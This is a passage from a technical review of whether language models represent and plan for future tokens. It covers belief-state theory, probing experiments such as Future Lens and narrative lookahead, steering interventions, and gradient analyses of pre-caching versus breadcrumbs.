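Comparison with a baseline partly answers this view. The *Future Lens* experiments, for example, include a bigram baseline, which uses only statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a probe that reads the hidden state predicts later tokens better than this baseline, the hidden state contains more information than pair statistics can supply. But a defender of the view can always ask for a stronger baseline. A model computes its hidden states from the earlier tokens, so they can't contain more information about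 later tokens than those earlier tokens do. A good enough predictor that read the whole text so far would therefore match any probe.

Better probing therefore can't settle the matter. A more informative test is to keep the recent words the same and vary something further back, such as the word that a line of verse has to rhyme with. If the hidden states at the shared words then predict different endings, short sequences don't explain the difference. A defender of the view could still say that the model encodes a longer regularity but doesn't use it until the last word. Answering that objection requires an intervention that tests for backward planning. If changing the suspected representation changes what the model writes, the regularity of English can't explain the change, because the input text is the same in both runs.

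## What a perfect next-token predictor must encode about the future

A perfect predictor, unlike real language models, gives every next token its true probability after every text that can occur. We can prove some things about what such a predictor must contain, but they depend on how it stores the past.

### From the next token to every continuation

A perfect next-token predictor also fixes the probability of every longer continuation. The chain rule works for continuations just as it does for whole texts:

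P(barked loudly | The dog) = P(barked | The dog) × P(loudly | The dog barked)

If the two factors are 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.2. The probability that "loudly" comes two words after "dog" is the sum of these products over every word that could come between them. Suppose the only other candidate is "slept", also with probability 0.5, and "loudly" follows it with probability 0.1. The total is then 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

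So a predictor that is perfect on next tokens also gives the right probabilities for later ones. But this is a property of the whole predictor, since getting the 0.25 requires running it on "The dog barked" and "The dog slept" as well as on "The dog". A table with one row for every possible text, each listing the correct probabilities for the next word, would be a perfect predictor, yet its row for "The dog" would contain nothing about "loudly". We therefore can't determine from the chain rule whether any one hidden state contains information about later tokens.

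### Pasts with the same future

A predictor can forget any detail of the past that makes no difference to the future. *Tools for network dynamics* credits Crutchfield and Young (1989) with a programme for modelling systems on this basis, now called computational mechanics. Its central concept is the causal state. Two pasts u and v belong to the same causal state if

P(future | u) = P(future | v)

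for every possible future, however long. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. They also proved that no simpler set of states predicts equally well. Their proofs assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, which is at best roughly true of text.

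A belief state is a similar idea for a process with hidden states. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows how the process works but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. After each token, the observer updates it with Bayes' rule:

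new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(emit the token and move to j | state i)

The belief state determines the probability of every future, so two pasts that lead to the same belief also share a causal state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The hidden state is the place in this cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown place would have these beliefs:

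| Tokens seen | Belief that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | P(next token is 1) | P(the token after that is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. A predictor that only ever had to make one prediction could treat them as the same. Similarly, Shalizi and Crutchfield note that their theorem shows causal states are the simplest choice for predicting futures of all lengths, but that a coarser grouping can be enough to predict a limited number of tokens.

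### Why a recurrent predictor must keep them apart

A next-token predictor, however, has to make a prediction at every position. Suppose it has treated "1 0" and "0 1" as the same, and the next token is 0. The token after "1 0 0" is certain to be 1, while the token after "0 1 0" is certain to be 0. If the predictor has kept no other record of the past, it must get one of them wrong.

Recurrent networks are in this position. They read one token at a time and carry forward a memory, which is all they keep of the text so far:

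memory = f(previous memory, current token)

prediction = g(memory)

Suppose a recurrent network gives the correct next-token probabilities at every step, and two pasts u and v leave it with the same memory. If the same token follows both, f receives the same inputs, so the memories stay equal. The same holds for each later token that follows both. Equal memories give equal next-token probabilities, and since these are correct, the chain rule implies that every continuation is equally likely after u and after v. So if some continuation is more likely after one past than after the other, the two pasts must leave different memories.

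A recurrent network that predicts the next token perfectly must therefore keep information about the whole future. The proof doesn't establish what form that information takes. The two memories may differ in a way that no linear probe could detect, and neither has to contain a representation of any particular later word.

The proof also applies only to a perfect predictor. A network may fail to encode a distinction that rarely helps prediction, such as who the culprit is in a detective novel, and still have almost the lowest possible loss.

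### Why the proof fails for transformers

Consider a language with only two texts, "a x y a" and "b x y b", which are equally likely. Nobody can predict the first letter better than by chance, so the lowest possible loss on it is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After that, every token is certain:

| Text so far | Next token | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | a or b | 0.69 |
| a, or b | x | 0 |
| a x, or b x | y | 0 |
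| a x y, or b x y | a, or b | 0 |

At "x" the next token is "y" in both texts, so the first letter doesn't help predict it. A recurrent network must still keep the letter in memory at this point, because it can't reread earlier tokens and the letter is needed to predict the last token, two positions later. If the letter is lost, the network can only predict the last token at chance, so its loss on that token is 0.69 and its average loss doubles from 0.17 to 0.35.

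At "y", a transformer's attention can read the hidden state at the first position and copy the letter from there. The hidden states at "x" can therefore be identical in both texts at every layer, in which case no probe could tell from them which letter is coming. Another transformer might also copy the letter into the hidden states at "x". Both transformers reach the lowest possible loss, as does the recurrent network, so the loss does not determine whether the hidden state at "x" contains information about the last token.

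The proof for recurrent models also applies to a transformer if we count the hidden states at all positions together as its memory. But this result is almost uninformative, because that memory includes the hidden state at the first token, which already identifies the letter. We want to know whether a single hidden state represents later tokens, and the proof doesn't establish what any single hidden state in a transformer must encode.

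Shai and colleagues argue that a model would learn about the distant future because a distinction it discards now could be missing when it matters later. This is right for a recurrent network, but in a transformer the earlier tokens are still available, at least until the text outgrows the context window. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and only hypothesize that a perfect transformer must have all the information relevant to the future somewhere in the layers at each position. The two-text language is a counterexample to this as a strict requirement. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, overstate the earlier result when they write that it showed transformers "must" represent the distribution over the entire future.

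### When looking back is not enough

A transformer does only a limited amount of computation at each position. That is enough to copy a letter, but predicting a later token may take more computation than one position allows.

Suppose a text consists of ten random two-digit numbers followed by the last digit of the sum of their cubes. The cubes don't help the model predict the next number, which is random. But if the model waits until the last position to compute them, it has to collect all ten numbers and cube each one there, which a small network may not be able to do. If it computes each cube at the position of its number, attention only has to gather the results. A small enough transformer would therefore have to compute cubes before the last position to reach the lowest loss. The sine task of Wu and colleagues is similar.

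Early work adds to the total computation but not to the number of sequential steps. Attention at each layer reads what the previous layer produced at earlier positions, so any chain of computation passes through each layer only once, wherever it starts. Early work therefore helps when a problem splits into parts that the model can compute in parallel, such as cubing ten numbers. In this example, the early hidden states must contain the cubes, not the final digit, which isn't yet determined when the model reads the first number.

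Storing results for later may also compete with predicting the next token when both use the same hidden states, as Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) propose in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They added an extra position after every token, so that one position could make the prediction and the other could supply later positions with information. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, for instance from 2.458 to 2.390 in a model with about 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the gain came from the extra computation, since a control model with the same extra positions but without the separation reached 2.410. The remaining difference suggests that the two jobs interfere with each other, so a real model might leave out information about later tokens even where storing it would help.

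### Belief states in trained transformers

A perfect transformer may or may not represent the future at each position, so what trained ones do is an empirical matter. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, on sequences from hidden Markov models. Because they had designed the processes, they could calculate the correct belief state b for every input. They then used linear regression to look for a map from the hidden state a to the belief state:

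b ≈ Wa + c

One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives state A a probability of 0.85. If a second A follows, this rises to 0.97. If a B follows instead, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The observer's beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

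The regression recovered the same fractal from the transformer's last layer, even when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression had not simply forced the data into the expected shape. The fit also improved as training lowered the loss.

Mess3 can't show whether a transformer keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. With these settings, the probability that the next token is A is about 0.11 + 0.66 × (belief in state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the beliefs. A model needs this information at the last layer just to predict the next token, although it doesn't need to arrange it so that a linear map can read it.

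In the other process, different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before the first bit, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1, but the probabilities of the sequences that follow differ in these three cases. There are 36 belief states, including those of an observer who doesn't yet know the place in the cycle, and many of them share a next-token prediction.

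Here the regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the last. It could when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states from all the layers at a position into one long vector. The distances between the points that the regression produced then closely matched the distances between the corresponding belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

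This is better evidence that a transformer can contain more than the next-token prediction, but the comparison is slightly biased toward the theory. The regression fitted its points to the beliefs, so they were bound to resemble beliefs more than next-token predictions. Joining the layers also gives the regression more inputs. But the number of inputs stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain why the fit improved over that time for this process too.

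The experiment also doesn't show that the loss on later tokens caused the model to encode this information. Some of it would be there anyway, because the hidden state at the first bit identifies that bit. Tracking the place in the cycle takes more computation, but the model also needs it for the next token, to tell whether that token is random or determined by the last two. Breadcrumbs could therefore explain much of the result.

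Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand for this process. It predicts perfectly, but its hidden states do not represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear arrangement found in the trained model, which must come from training or the architecture.

Recurrent networks should represent beliefs too, since the proof applies to them if they predict perfectly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports linear representations of beliefs in both transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs.

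### Rebuilding the belief at every position

Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, with each belief computed from the one before. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it must do something else. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what, using a transformer with one layer trained on Mess3. Attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each token so far:

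approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (correction for each earlier token, including the current one)

Each token's correction depends on which token it is and how far back it is. With one setting of the process, the correction's size is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a token five places back counts for about 5% as much as the current one. The corrections don't account for how tokens interact, so they produce a fractal with a different shape from the correct one. The MLP then bends it into nearly the correct shape.

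With a single layer, attention can read only the original token vectors at earlier positions. The belief that the model computes at one position never reaches a later one, so the loss on later tokens can't have trained the model to compute it at the earlier position. The model uses each belief only to predict the next token, then builds a new one at the next position. The model therefore has a belief state without pre-caching, even though that state determines the probabilities of all later tokens.

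Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a similar model in quite different terms. They trained a one-layer transformer on a hidden Markov model with three states and found that its attention was concentrated on a few recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. Such a predictor adds up a contribution from each recent token, based on the token's identity and how long ago it came, as attention does in Piotrowski and colleagues' model. On processes this simple, tracking a belief about the hidden state and combining statistics about the last few tokens can therefore be almost the same computation.

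### Larger processes and interventions

These processes have three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. For anything like natural language, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, a complete belief state would need more numbers than a model's hidden state has, so the model would have to compress it.

A predictor can store its beliefs in fewer numbers by tracking independent parts of a process separately. If a process consists of ten independent parts with three states each, a joint belief has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, but ten separate beliefs have only 30. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such processes keep a separate set of directions for each part, even when the hidden state is large enough to hold the joint belief.

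Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to parts that influence each other, such as two agents that respond to each other. A linear map recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. They also intervened, which Shai and colleagues had not done. When they replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different sequence would have produced, the model's next-token probabilities moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief, so the model was using its belief about that agent. The same method did not work on every process they tried.

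Their intervention measured the effect on the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the part of a belief that matters only later. Testing that would require swapping two beliefs that give the same next-token prediction, as "1 0" and "0 1" do, and checking the predictions for later tokens. If those didn't change, the model would presumably be rebuilding its beliefs from the earlier tokens.

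Dai and colleagues also tested 12 pre-trained language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from hidden Markov models. As the sequences got longer, the language models' predictions approached those of an observer who knew the process. However, no single comparison method matched the language models' behaviour throughout. Some information that a probe could read in earlier layers also had no effect on the output, because later layers bypassed it.

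Nobody can yet run the same experiment on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the hidden states of English and calculate what a perfect reader would believe after each word. Researchers have to look for representations of particular later tokens instead.

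## Reading later tokens from earlier hidden states

Researchers can take a language model's hidden state at one position and try to predict later tokens from it. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) seem to have been the first to do this systematically, in *Future Lens*. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and about six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". Its hidden states at "in" must lead to "New", the next token. Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether a single one of those states also contains information about "York" and "City".

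### Three ways to read one hidden state

The simplest method is a linear map. It takes the hidden state at "in" from one layer and estimates the final-layer hidden state at the next position, from which GPT-J predicts "York":

final-layer state at "New" ≈ W × (hidden state at "in")

GPT-J's own output step then converts the estimate into a token. Pal and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer and distance, using 100,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset. They got similar results with a linear map from the hidden state directly to a score for each vocabulary item.

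The second method transplants a hidden state into an unrelated prompt. While GPT-J reads a prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", the experimenters replace the last token's hidden state in one layer with the one from "in". If GPT-J then predicts "New", the information must have come from the transplanted state, because the new prompt has nothing to do with New York.

A generic prompt may be bad at bringing out such information, so for the third method Pal and colleagues replaced the words of the prompt with ten vectors. They left GPT-J unchanged and trained the vectors to make the run with the transplanted state match the original run's prediction of the later token as closely as possible. They trained a separate set of vectors for each layer and used the same set for every text.

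The table shows how often each method's top choice for the token two places ahead ("York" in the example) matched GPT-J's own:

| Method | Accuracy two tokens ahead |
|---|---|
| Bigram baseline | 20.1% |
| Transplant into a generic prompt | about 20% |
| Linear map | about 25% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | over 48% |

The two approximate figures are for layer 14 and combine separate results for short and long tokens, weighted by how common each was.

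The learned prompt worked best on hidden states from the middle layers, but accuracy for the immediate next token was highest at the last layer. This makes sense if the last layers mainly compute the next prediction, while earlier layers also hold information that later positions can use.

Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in the next token. Two tokens ahead, accuracy was 26% when confidence was below 30%, 57% and 77% in the two middle ranges, and 95% when confidence was above 90%. A confident prediction often means that the text is in the middle of something familiar, so the token after next may also be easy to predict. Names such as "New York" don't seem to explain the result, because accuracy within multi-token names was slightly lower, at 44%.

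### What the learned prompt receives

The 48% figure is probably too high for text in general. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and these are likely to be more predictable than average.

In the transplant methods, GPT-J also receives the tokens between the transplanted state and the token it predicts. It predicts "York" from the transplanted state followed by "New", and "City" from that state followed by "New York". Within names, accuracy fell only from 44% at two tokens ahead to 37% at four, but at four GPT-J had also received two more tokens of the name. Pal and colleagues calculated the bigram baseline only for two tokens ahead, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy at longer distances comes from the hidden state.

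Without the transplanted state, GPT-J could predict only from the extra token, "New", because the learned vectors are the same for every text. A bigram model, which also predicts each token from the one before, was right 20.1% of the time, so most of the difference between 20% and 48% probably comes from the hidden state. But the hidden state may be contributing little more than information about the last few words. A model that predicted from "located in New" would also do better than a bigram model, and Pal and colleagues did not test one.

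The linear maps receive no tokens in between, so they provide cleaner evidence. They scored about 25%, only slightly better than the bigram baseline, but they weren't given the next word, "New".

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) concludes from decoding experiments like *Future Lens* that planning mainly concerns the near future and does not extend evenly over a whole response. But *Future Lens* tests only up to four tokens ahead, so it can't show whether hidden states carry information about tokens fifty positions ahead.

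### Properties of a whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states encode properties of its whole answer before it writes any of it. They used four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and the corresponding base models, which lack the chat training. They recorded the hidden states at the end of each prompt and let the model write its most probable answer. Then they trained small MLP probes to predict a property of the answer from those hidden states.

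The probes predicted how many tokens the answer would contain, how many steps a maths solution would take, which of four animals a story would introduce, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Other probes predicted whether the model would get a hard question right and whether it would correctly judge a factual claim.

Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual ones for the chat models, and more weakly for the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes did better than random guessing for both kinds of model, even when Dong and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another, such as a different collection of stories. Within each model family, probes worked better on larger models.

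Random guessing is a weak baseline here. One of the prompts is about why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and another is about how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Anyone can guess that the first answer will be longer. Whether a model will answer a medical question correctly also depends partly on how hard the question is. A probe could therefore beat random guessing by recognising which questions are hard or need long answers, without reading a plan from the hidden states.

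Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. The chat models' estimates correlated only slightly better, and far less than the probes' predictions. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more planning information than the models can report. But the probes were trained on many examples of each model's answers, whereas the models had at most a few examples in the prompt. A fairer test would compare the probes with a predictor trained on the same examples but given only the text of the prompts.

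Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties while the models were writing. The probes were accurate at first, got worse in the middle of the answer and improved again near the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then more local writing, then a clearer plan. But they trained these probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dropped only because the information takes a different form in the middle of an answer.

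### When the text gives the answer away

A probe may succeed only because the text reveals the answer, and this can be easy to miss. In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a model reads the rules of a small graph and chooses between two actions, A and B. Each action leads along its own branch to a reward. The experiment then tests whether a probe can identify a state on the branch that the model did not choose.

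Sion first planned to use the last state on that branch as the target, but a check of 300 pilot tasks found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could have found it by comparing the printed rewards, without following either branch, so Sion chose a different target before recording any hidden states.

Sion distinguishes between a model containing information about a possible future, the model actively working that future out, and that information influencing its behavior. A successful probe is evidence only that the information is present. Even for that, it helps to know whether the probe does better than a predictor given the same text.

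In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for stories. They collected 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as changing a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world or more than one of these. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human judges accepted 92% of the events.

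At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun. The text predictors used an embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from a text, of exactly the same part of the story. One version embedded the whole story so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. Jung and colleagues measured success by average precision, on which 1 is perfect and a constant guess scores as much as the label's frequency. For the next event, the results were:

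| Model | Probe's score | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The text predictors account for well over half of the probes' gain over label frequency in every model. The probes beat label frequency for at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they never did significantly better than both text predictors. Most of the gain seems to reflect what any attentive reader could expect. If two brothers are feuding, for example, further changes in their relationship are likely for several scenes. Without the text predictors, the experiment would have looked like evidence that models look ahead over a third of a story.

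The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text predictor might remove it. Breadcrumbs could also explain part of it, since a hidden state that predicts the immediate next token can also help predict the next event. For example, a hidden state that favours an opening quotation mark makes a conversation more likely, and conversations often change relationships.

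### Quantities that a solution will need

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the text completely by generating their own arithmetic problems. The problems describe quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, but they have the same structure as this one:

X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2. What is Y?

The shortest solution calculates X, then Y, and leaves out E. Ye and colleagues trained a small model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on problems with solutions like this. It solved 99% of new problems of the same difficulty and almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. To do this, it has to distinguish X from E before it writes either.

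Ye and colleagues tested whether this distinction is present before the solution begins. After the question, they added the name of one quantity between two markers. A linear classifier then read the final-layer hidden state at the closing marker and predicted whether the quantity was necessary. They also allowed a small trainable change to the model's input vectors to adapt it to the unusual format. The classifier was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. Both figures are far above those from always guessing the more common answer or applying the same method to a transformer with random parameters.

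Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it starts writing. Their method doesn't quite show this, because the model processes the added name before the classifier reads anything. The model could use the name's positions to look back at the problem and work out whether the named quantity is necessary. A random transformer can't do this, so comparing the model with one doesn't rule it out. The result does show that the trained model needs very little further computation to get the answer.

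The classifier's mistakes provide better evidence. Ye and colleagues changed the question in some generated problems, making them unlike the training data. On these, the model sometimes reached the right answer but calculated quantities it didn't need. The classifier had wrongly labelled these quantities as necessary in about 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the difficulty and format of the problems. Over all quantities in such problems, it was wrong at most about 10% of the time. A program that solved the problems correctly would not have made these mistakes, so the classifier was reading something about how this particular model would behave.

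This is still a correlation. A confusing problem might cause both the classifier and the model to make mistakes, and Ye and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether the unnecessary step would disappear. The information may also be useful immediately, because to write its first line the model must pick a necessary quantity that it can already calculate. Finding one may involve tracing back from the question through most of the other quantities.

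The model also encodes relationships that it may never need. Ye and colleagues applied the same method to problems followed by their question, before the model had read the question. They could tell with about 99% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. The model may again have done some of the work at the added positions, but if it was preparing for a question it had not yet read, that would be hard to explain by how much the preparation helps predict a single next token.

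### Routes that the model does not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did not use probes, which may compute the answer themselves. They measured mutual information instead, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is zero if A and B are independent. Hidden states contain too many numbers for a direct estimate, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained networks to compress sets of hidden states into a limited number of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. Their estimate depends on what information the compression keeps.

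Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar. They measured the mutual information between a code for the hidden states over the whole prompt and codes for the final-layer states at the tokens the model wrote next. Ten tokens after the first prediction, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value.

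In the second task, the prompt listed a graph's edges in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On short paths, with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about the first, so the information did not steadily decline. The model may be working backwards from the goal, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest. How far ahead a model's hidden states are informative therefore depends on what the task requires, which may be why experiments on different kinds of text disagree.

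Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. This made it possible to look for information about a correct path that the model did not write. Using only graphs that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated:

ratio = I(prompt code; unchosen correct path) / I(prompt code; decoy path)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the prompt's code is no more informative about the unchosen path than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 on short paths, where the model was right 92% of the time. On long paths, which have four nodes between the start and the goal, the ratio was 1.45 and the model was right 60% of the time.

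The decoy is a good control because its edges are in the prompt too. A record of only which edges the prompt contains would not obviously favour the unchosen correct path over the decoy. But the ratio doesn't show that the model compares the two correct paths and chooses between them. A model that marks every node connecting the start to the goal, then follows whichever it reaches first, could produce the same result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

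Sion looked for representations of unchosen paths in Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, and did not find them. Sion switched the probe's target from the last state to the second state on the unchosen branch. The tasks came in pairs that differed in this branch but had the same best action, and the probe had to pick the right state out of six for both tasks in a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from random guessing. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

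This is not good evidence that the information was absent. In later checks, Sion found that the probe's method couldn't reliably recover even some labels that were printed in the prompt. Sion also noticed that once a decoder had identified the chosen state, it could find the unchosen one by elimination.

The next version removed this shortcut. Sion made pairs of tasks with the same choice and the same two candidate states, B and C, but B continued the unchosen branch in one task and C continued it in the other. Sion also kept each candidate's vector the same in both tasks. A decoder that used only the choice and the candidates would give the same answer both times and be right exactly half the time. The new probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.18), although it passed tests on information that Sion knew to be present.

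The two experiments are compatible. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied small transformers trained only to find paths, and pooled hidden states from the whole prompt. Sion recorded hidden states only at the last position before the answer, in a model that chose the right action on 80% of the harder tasks. A model could work out both branches at earlier positions and pass only its choice to the last one.

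### Whether the model uses the information

None of these studies fully answers the objection that a probe may read information the model doesn't use. Jung and colleagues come closest, because they compared the probes with text predictors and also intervened on what the probes found.

In OLMo, the researchers took the direction that the probe used to predict a change in a relationship and added it to the hidden states at every step while the model wrote a new story. At one strength, adding the direction raised the share of relationship changes by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At double that strength, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33, but more stories became repetitive or broke down. Adding a random direction lowered the share, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the increase.

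The same method failed in Gemma, where the probes had scored highest. Adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the number of relationship events at higher strengths, and much of the text became incoherent. A probe's accuracy in predicting later text therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its direction controls that text. In OLMo, the intervention lasted for the entire story, so the result shows that the direction can influence what kind of story the model writes, but not that the hidden state at the end of one event normally determines the next.

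The transplants in *Future Lens* are also interventions, and they show that GPT-J can use a hidden state to produce a later token, at least with a specially trained prompt. With generic prompts, accuracy was no better than the bigram baseline. When GPT-J generates text normally, it may rely on the hidden state at "in", or it may attend to "Madison Square Garden" again after generating "New".

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the properties they decoded influence the answer. For animals in stories, the influence at the last token of the prompt seems small. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the hidden states at that token, the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases in every model they tested. The probe may have detected only that the story's first sentence makes some animals more likely than others.

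The continuations also show little sign of preparation for later words. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing a car. Many other animals could be small and curious, so even if the model had already selected "fox", it didn't need to choose the preceding words to suit it. To find backward planning, researchers need sentences in which an earlier word has to fit a later one.

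## How the loss on later tokens shapes earlier hidden states

Probes can decode information about later tokens from earlier hidden states, but this doesn't show why the information is there. It may be a side effect of predicting the next token, or training may have produced it because it lowers the loss on later tokens. The second explanation is possible because later positions use earlier hidden states through attention.

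### Gradients from later positions

The gradient of a loss lists, for each of a model's parameters, how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has read "The dog barked" and must predict "loudly". Attention at "barked" reads from the hidden states at "dog", so the loss on "loudly" has a gradient with respect to those states, even though the token to predict at "dog" was "barked".

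A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so its total gradient mixes all these effects. Wu and colleagues separate them by imagining that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction at position j, then

gradient of the total loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ), over all i ≤ j

There are no terms with i > j, because no position can read later ones. For "The dog barked loudly", that leaves six terms:

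| Computation at | Loss on "dog" | Loss on "barked" | Loss on "loudly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | next token | later token | later token |
| dog | none | next token | later token |
| barked | none | none | next token |

The "next token" terms lie on the diagonal, and the "later token" terms lie off it. Only the "later token" terms can train a position to compute information that helps with predictions beyond its own.

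A sequence with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds in training checkpoints of the open model Pythia-410M. Despite being fewer, the diagonal terms together consistently gave a larger gradient than the off-diagonal terms.

The off-diagonal terms also don't affect all layers equally. No attention layer uses the last layer's output, so only the loss on the next token can adjust it. Much of the upper half of trained models seems to behave similarly. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that changing the hidden states of earlier tokens has far less effect in the top 30–50% of layers than in lower layers. The upper layers can therefore specialise in the next token, which fits Pal and colleagues' finding that later tokens are easiest to read from the middle layers.

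### Preparing in hidden states but not in words

Before these measurements were made, janus (2023) argued in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that gradient training optimises each hidden state for every later position that attends to it, so a model will predict the next token somewhat less accurately in order to predict later ones better. On this view, a model should do much of its preparation for later tokens at positions where the next token is easy to predict. Caspar Oesterheld commented on the post that the trade-off comes from limited capacity, and that a model with unlimited capacity could prepare for later tokens without predicting the next one any worse.

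However, the off-diagonal terms can't reward a model for choosing words that make later words easier to predict. Under teacher forcing, the next input is always the true token, so the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows. In the post, janus calls this consequence-blindness.

Oesterheld gives an example in which one part of a model must output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a second part must then output the eleventh, 89. The second part is too small to work out 89 on its own, but it can add. The first part could help by putting the ninth number, 34, in the last decimals of its answer, 55.0000000000034. Training would not reward this, because the second part receives the true 55 as input instead of the first part's answer, and the extra decimals only make the first answer less accurate.

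When a model trains on fixed text, the loss on a later token can train it to store information in earlier hidden states that helps predict that token, but can't train it to steer the text towards that token. The model may still learn to predict writers who steer their own text, since that helps it predict the next token.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and two ways to measure them

The off-diagonal terms exist in every ordinary transformer but may have little effect. Pre-caching happens only if they change what the model computes. If the breadcrumbs explanation is right, these terms add little, because what the model computes to predict the next token is already useful at later positions.

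Wu and colleagues test this by removing those terms. In myopic training, later positions read earlier hidden states as usual, but the gradient stops when it reaches them. Each position then learns to do the best it can with whatever the earlier positions happen to provide. Formally, parameters μ are myopic if θ = μ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(μ, …, μ, θ)

where ℓᵢ depends on the parameters used at positions 1 to i, in that order. The earlier positions keep μ, and only the parameters at the current position vary.

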